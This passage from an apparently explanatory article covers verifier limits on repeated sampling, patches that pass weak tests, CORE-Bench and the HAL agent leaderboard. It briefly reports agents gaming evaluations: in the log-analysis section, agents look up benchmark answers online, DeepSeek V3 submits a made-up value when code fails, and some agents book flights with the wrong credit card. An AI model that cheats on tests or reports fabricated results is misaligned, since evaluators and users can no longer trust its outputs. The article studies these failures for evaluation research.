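mπ / (mπ + 1 − π),

where π is the model's single-sample accuracy on that question and m is how many times likelier a right answer is than a wrong one to clear a very high pass mark. (Formally, m is the slope at the origin of the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong ones.) In the Llama example m is 4, because the verifier accepts every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones, and the formula gives the same 37% on hard tasks. With m = 40 the ceiling on those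 tasks would be 86%. If some right answers score higher than every wrong one, accuracy reaches 100%.

Taking the highest-scoring of N answers leads to the same limit as N grows. So the ceiling exists, but it depends on how good the verifier is at its strictest, which small trials may not reveal. When a small Qwen model answered one grade-school problem, several verifiers gave almost the same accuracy for up to three answers and then diverged. Dorner and colleagues prove that, in general, the same early results can be followed by no further improvement or by eventual perfect accuracy.

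Measuring the verifier's errors directly is safer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) does this for 144 pairings of a solver model with a verifier model. The expected gain, calculated from one round of checking, predicted the actual gain from resampling, and predicted it better with ten attempts than with three.

The best evidence that a weaker model can catch up with a stronger one comes from *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025). In that study, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 answers to each question, scored every answer repeatedly, and compared the top ones directly. It solved 8 of 15 problems from AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, up from 1 with a single attempt and 4 with a majority vote. The published result for OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview was 7. On one problem, only one of the 200 answers was right, while 124 gave the same wrong number.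 Gemini gave the right answer a score of 98% and the common wrong answer at most 36%.

Gemini also checked answers more accurately as the pool grew, picking a right one more often when the pool contained at least one. Zhao and colleagues think this is because a larger pool is more likely to include a right answer with a clear, complete argument, which is easier to verify. This counts against the resampling paper's remark that ranking answers does not scale with the number of samples. Gemini's lead over o1-preview is less certain, because the scores come from single runs. On one reasoning test, Gemini's search scored 69%, while o1-preview scored 67% in the published results but 77% when Zhao and colleagues ran it themselves.

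*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that finer scores, repeated evaluation and separate criteria all make model verifiers better at picking answers. But repetition doesn't always help. Iyengar compared one verdict from a randomly chosen model with the majority of nine verdicts. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the majority added 4.8 points with 64 answers to choose from. On a set of competition math problems it added almost nothing, because a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judge models.

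Using a verifier earlier, to discard unfinished solutions, can solve fewer problems than plain repeated sampling. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared the two methods in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, counting a problem as solved if any final answer was right. On grade-school problems, search with one type of verifier scored more than 20 points higher than repeated sampling with one final answer, but about 5 points lower with 32. On harder problems the deficit reached almost 30 points. Most failures occurred because the verifier had discarded every partial solution that could have led to the right answer. In plain resampling, rejecting a right answer only means another attempt is needed, but rejecting a partial solution during search can permanently rule out the right answer. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* likewise starts from the observation that small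 errors in a learned verifier can grow into complete failures as a model writes its answer step by step.

An imperfect check can still be much better than none. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain conditions, methods that use verification beat methods that only imitate worked solutions, and that the gap grows with computation. They found that common models meet these conditions.

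The ceiling may also affect training. Developers often train reasoning models on answers that passed a verifier, and Stroebl and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that false positives in that data hold weaker models back. Dorner and colleagues offer some theoretical support by showing that, with weak enough regularisation (the penalty for departing from the original model), training a model to pass a fixed verifier gives the same distribution of answers as resampling against it.

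### Code that passes its tests but is wrong

The models in the original experiments are now old and the tasks were easy, but later studies found the same problem in real software. Most of them use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 SWE-bench problems in which an agent must write a patch to fix a reported issue. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a patch to Django, a web framework, that changed how Django escapes special characters. The patch passed every test, but the tests checked only the escaped text and not the code that processes web addresses, which needed a matching change.

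*SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests by targeting code they had missed and by writing plausible wrong patches for the new tests to catch. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before, or about 20%. *SWE-Proof* (2026) used an AI auditor to look for inputs on which an agent's patch behaves differently from the official one, and rejected 26.8% of patches that had passed.

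These figures may include some valid patches, since a fix can differ from the official one and still be correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that the SWE-ABS team had to remove or revise new tests on 53 of the 500 tasks because the tests required details of the official patch. It also describes an OpenAI audit of 138 tasks, which found that some original tests required things not mentioned in the issue.

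Software maintainers are stricter still. In March METR (2026) reported that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after it adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. METR does not treat this as a basic limit on the agents' ability, because the agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike a human developer, had no chance to respond to feedback. The result does suggest that the tests miss other problems besides incorrect code.

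### Why proof checkers are exempt

With an oracle verifier, f is zero and the ceiling is 100% on any task the model has some chance of solving. A model that finds a proof once in 10,000 attempts needs 10,000 attempts on average, which it can make in parallel, so the only limit is the budget. The ceiling argument is therefore no reason to doubt that huge searches for computer-checked proofs can succeed.

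*SWE-Proof* applies this approach to ordinary software. The agent has to fix a real issue and prove that its code meets a formal specification, a mathematical description of what the code should do. When agents wrote their own specifications in structured English, patches that passed the tests but behaved differently from the official fix made up 27.0 percentage points of their pass rate. With formal specifications, this fell to 0.1 percentage points.

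However, the guarantee covers only the formal statement. If someone translates a problem into formal language incorrectly, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. For most work, such as planning a trip or writing a report, nobody has a complete formal statement to check against.

Success is also easy to recognise in much of cybersecurity. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that risk assessments should account for how much computation an attacker could use.

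## What benchmark runs and agent logs show: CORE-Bench and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Most scientific work has no such clear sign of success. One routine task that nearly does is running the code behind a published paper to see whether it produces the same results. Researchers call this computational reproducibility, and attempts often fail. In a 2022 challenge, independent researchers could fully reproduce only 18 of 28 machine-learning papers that came with code and data. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), which has Stroebl among its five authors, tests agents on this task.

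### What an agent has to do in CORE-Bench

The benchmark has 270 tasks from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine, with code in Python or R. Each paper appears at three levels of difficulty:

- Easy: the agent gets the output of a successful run and only has to find the right results in it.
- Medium: the agent gets a Dockerfile (a recipe that installs the right software automatically) and instructions for running it.
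- Hard: the agent gets only the code, the data and a README file with the researchers' own notes.

On a hard task, the agent has to work out which software libraries the code needs, install versions that work together, find the right command and run it. It then searches the output to answer one or more questions, such as what test accuracy a neural network reached or what correlation a plot shows. To pass, it has to answer every question about a paper correctly. Developers can practise on 45 of the papers, and the other 45 form the test.

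Some code gives slightly different results each time it runs. Siegel and colleagues therefore ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the result of a further run 95% of the time. If the three results have mean m and standard deviation s, the interval is m ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3), or about five standard deviations on either side. The answers to only 17 of the 181 questions vary between runs. For the rest, s is zero and the interval around a numerical answer is a single value, which later caused problems.

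The best agent in 2024 was CORE-Agent, which the group built in a few days by adding hints and a format check to AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent. With GPT-4o, it solved 60% of the easy tasks, 58% of the medium ones and 21% of the hard ones. Plain AutoGPT solved only 7% of the hard tasks. Agents often got stuck trying to install the same library repeatedly. Increasing the spending limit from $4 to $10 per task only raised accuracy on the hard practice tasks from 26% to 31%.

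All the papers come from CodeOcean, a website that hosts research code in ready-to-run packages. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises this choice because it favours projects that already reproduce. Siegel and colleagues chose CodeOcean because checking an ordinary paper can take hours and they wanted to test the agent rather than the paper. They also excluded code that ran for more than 45 minutes. A high score therefore shows that an agent can reproduce fairly tidy research, but not that it can recognise a paper whose results don't hold up.

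### How HAL separates the model from the scaffold

CORE-Bench came with software that ran each task on its own virtual machine, which cut a full test from over 20 days to about two hours. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to other groups' benchmarks. The paper introduces both the leaderboard (HAL) and its software (the HAL harness).

The harness separates the benchmark, which supplies the tasks and the scoring rule, from the scaffold, which only has to provide one function that takes a task and returns an answer. A translation layer lets the scaffold call models from different companies in the same way. For each task, the harness sets up an isolated environment, runs the scaffold, passes the answer to the benchmark's scorer, and logs every call to the model. It calculates the cost from the tokens in those logs, and anyone can update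 the prices later.

A researcher can therefore change the model and keep everything else the same. Earlier researchers had rarely done this. They had tested four or more of the same models in a single scaffold on only two of HAL's nine benchmarks.

Kapoor and colleagues made 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000. The benchmarks cover web browsing, programming, scientific research and customer service.

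### Cost, reasoning effort and choice of scaffold

The most expensive model tested, Claude Opus 4.1, was on the Pareto frontier of cost and accuracy in only one of the nine benchmarks. It cost $15 per million input tokens, against $1.25 for GPT-5, and was rarely accurate enough to justify the higher price. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a very cheap model, was on the frontier most often, in seven benchmarks. But a cheap enough model can reach the frontier while failing most tasks, because the group counts using no agent at all as a point with zero cost and zero accuracy.

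More reasoning effort did not raise accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Each comparison used the same model, scaffold and benchmark at two reasoning settings, for example Claude Opus 4.1 with no extended reasoning and with a 4,096-token reasoning budget. In the abstract, Kapoor and colleagues describe higher effort as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the 21 include ties. Gains in 15 of 36 comparisons are also close to what chance would produce if the extra effort made no difference.

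Small changes in score on Princeton University's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard mean little, because almost every entry comes from a single run of 45 tasks. One task is worth 2.2 percentage points. But some gains were large. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 53.1% at low effort and 64.8% at high effort, according to Princeton University's *HAL* page. The comparisons are good evidence that extra reasoning didn't reliably help the agents of 2025, but weak evidence that it harmed them.

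On Online Mind2Web, a web-navigation benchmark, GPT-5 in the SeeAct scaffold solved 42% of the tasks for $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use solved 40% for $1,577, about nine times as much. Kapoor and colleagues use this to illustrate the effect of scaffolds, but the agents also used different models, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Their comparisons using the same model in both scaffolds provide cleaner evidence. CORE-Agent beat HAL's general-purpose scaffold in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench, and a specialised scaffold beat it in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of those 24 comparisons.

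### Reading the logs

Unlike a score, the full logs show how an agent got its answer, but they came to 2.5 billion tokens, far too many for people to read. The HAL team therefore used Docent, a tool in which language models search logs for behaviour that matches a written description, and then checked a sample of the flagged cases by hand.

In eight cases on AssistantBench, a test of web research, agents found the benchmark's own answers online. In one example from Kirgis (2025), *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs*, a web search returned the benchmark's dataset, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet opened the page and found the answer. In another example, DeepSeek V3 couldn't get a paper's file to run and submitted a made-up value. Checking flagged cases shows how many are real, but not how many the tool missed, so there may have been more.

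Other failures would have been expensive in real use. Some agents on τ-bench, the simulated airline service desk, booked flights with the wrong credit card. The benchmark scores this as zero, the same as a harmless failure.

The HAL team also discovered a mistake in a scaffold from the logs. τ-bench's official code included an agent whose prompt contained worked examples, some of which were actual test tasks. The team found this only after paying for the runs, and it threw out the results.

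Kapoor and colleagues also found that agents that fixed a mistake partway through were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to solve the task, and agents that checked their results were 13% to 87% more likely to solve it. This doesn't show that checking causes success. An agent can only check a result after producing one, so a run that gets stuck installing software will usually count as a run without a check. Easy tasks also leave more time for checking. An evaluator could test whether checking helps by running the same tasks with and without an instruction to check. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, also advise against making causal claims from logs without an experiment.

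They also used logs to look for faulty tasks in τ-bench's airline section, and found problems in 25 of the 50. In nine tasks the official answer conflicted with the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. The team then recalculated how often each of 13 models solved a task in all five attempts. Without the faulty tasks, the average rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the models had solved the faulty ones in all five attempts less than 2% of the time. Some increase was likely, because the team had started its search with tasks that almost every agent failed. But it checked each task by hand, and another group had already found many of the same errors.

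The best score on HAL for this benchmark is 56%. Half of the tasks contain errors, so that could be closer to the highest legitimate score than it looks.

### How CORE-Bench went from 42% to 95%

In late November 2025, the HAL team published a score of 42% for Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.5 on the hard level of CORE-Bench. The model ran in CORE-Agent, which the team had rebuilt to work with any model. A few days later, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini told the team that Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. The team checked the result over three days and confirmed a score of 78%. On 3 December, Kapoor (2025) announced a corrected score of 95% in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

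The last 17 points came from grading errors that Carlini had found. Some answers differed from the official ones only by tiny rounding differences, which the zero-width intervals didn't allow. Some questions had more than one reasonable reading. The team went through eight such tasks by hand and marked them all correct. It also removed one task because the paper's data had disappeared from the web. That left two failures in 44 tasks. (The numbers add up only if the automatic grader had passed the removed task, even though nobody could reproduce its code any more.)

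Nobody had noticed these errors earlier because the best agents solved only about 20% of the tasks when the benchmark came out. Most failed before they could give a correct answer in an unexpected form. Kapoor concluded that automatic grading had worked for roughly the first 80% of the benchmark, and that a person had to grade the rest.

The switch of scaffold had a larger effect than the grading errors, and it varied by model:

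| Model | In CORE-Agent | In Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

(All scores are from before the grading corrections.)

The HAL team had assumed that models and scaffolds were only loosely linked, so that one scaffold could give a fair comparison of many models. But Opus 4.1 beat Opus 4.5 by nine points with CORE-Agent and trailed it by 36 with Claude Code. A single scaffold can therefore misrank models as well as underestimate them. Anyone relying on the team's leaderboard that November would have thought the best agents failed at about half of these tasks.

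Kapoor was unsure of the reason. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. If the first explanation is right, companies that make models have an advantage over independent developers, who can't train a model to suit their scaffold.

Kapoor said the team was considering looking for scaffolds that suit particular models and asking outsiders to contribute good ones. Kapoor thought AI companies should disclose the scaffold behind every score they publish. The team also planned to open a private test set that it had reserved for when an agent passed 80%, and to try agents on many ordinary papers. Kapoor thanked four team members for their work on the update, and Stroebl was not among them.

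*Can AI automate computational reproducibility?*, the 2024 AI As Normal Technology post that introduced CORE-Bench, said that automating science with AI wasn't within reach, but that AI could save a lot of time on well-defined tasks such as reproducing a paper's results. The result, which came only 15 months later, supports the claim about saving time. It has less bearing on the claim about automating science, since repeating a study is much easier than designing one.

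### What happened to the private test set

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) followed up on the announcement in June. Stroebl is not an author of this paper or of the team's other 2026 papers on log analysis and reliability.

The group rechecked the 45 hard tasks and found problems in 31. Fifteen had errors and 20 allowed a shortcut; four of these had both problems. In one task, the agent had to give the label of the blue line in a plot, which it could guess from the plotting software's default colours. In another, it could count rows in a file that came with the paper instead of reproducing anything. The group removed 16 tasks, corrected 15 and added 10 to make CORE-Bench v1.1, which has 39 tasks. The best agent solved all of them, and several others missed only one, so agents hadn't needed the shortcuts to reach high scores.

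The private test set seems to have become CORE-Bench OOD ("out of distribution"), which grew out of 30 unpublished tasks from the time of the original benchmark. Its final 19 tasks are mostly from engineering and physics, which the original didn't cover. Twelve agents, all built on OpenAI's Codex CLI scaffold, scored between 84% and 100%. This is decent evidence that the skill carries over to other fields, though with only 19 tasks, each one changes a score by about five percentage points. The group also dropped five tasks in a final review of failures only, which could raise scores but not lower them.

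The new scaffold results are more mixed than December's. GPT-5.4 scored 51% in CORE-Agent and 95% in Codex CLI, which fits the idea that models work best in their maker's scaffold. But Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task in CORE-Agent and only 92% in Claude Code, so CORE-Agent's instructions can't be a problem for strong models in general. Opus 4.5 scored 82% in CORE-Agent and 90% in Claude Code, a gap of three tasks, down from 16 in December. The tasks and grading had changed in between, so faults in the old benchmark may account for part of the original gap. Time limits also affected the results, since CORE-Agent had five hours per task and the other scaffolds had 45 minutes. Opus 4.6 ran out of time in Claude Code on at least one task after computing the right answer.

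Even updating a scaffold can change the result. GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher in one version of Codex CLI than in a later one, where the agent used far fewer commands and gave up sooner.

### Trying agents on ordinary papers

The large-scale test of ordinary papers has so far led to a small experiment. Nadgir and colleagues chose 20 papers from machine learning and social science, whether or not anyone had reproduced them before. Five of the study's authors, all with a master's degree in data science, made 50 attempts, each to reproduce one result from a paper. They worked alone in half the attempts and with GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI in the other half.

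Working alone took 2.11 times as long as working with the agent. The true difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 solo attempts hit the three-hour limit and none of the attempts with the agent did. In 19 of the 25 attempts with the agent, it did all the work after a person had started it. The experiment is more useful to a research group than another benchmark score, but the participants knew which condition they were in and were testing their own hypothesis. It also measured time rather than correctness, since the group had only the published results to compare with. It excluded papers with long-running code or data that wasn't freely available, which are common reasons why reproduction is hard.

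### The team's turn to reliability

Most of the team's other work in 2026 is about whether agents succeed reliably. Faulty tasks distort measurements of reliability as well as accuracy. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the known errors from τ-bench, agents' stated confidence matched their results much better, because a wrong answer key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident. Agents' ability to tell their successes from their failures improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, the set of general assistant tasks.

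Nadgir and colleagues ran five Codex CLI agents five more times each on CORE-Bench v1.1. The agents passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32% in their answers, and their confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Confidence fell when commands had failed during a run, but those failures were unrelated to whether the final answer was right. Rabanser and colleagues had found recent models better calibrated on other tasks, but that improvement may not extend to every kind of task.

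The more accurate agents were also more consistent, but this is little evidence against the group's claim that reliability lags behind capability. The tasks were too easy to really test the claim, because an agent that passes nearly every task has little room to be inconsistent.

The HAL leaderboard now covers 26,597 runs, but as of November 2026 the team had paused adding new models to concentrate on reliability. The top three entries on every benchmark use models from 2025, so the leaderboard is not a guide to current agents. The harness is still in use. Nadgir and colleagues ran their benchmark tests on it, and the Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* reports that HAL has accepted ReplicatorBench, a benchmark on replication, which means testing whether a finding holds up with new data.
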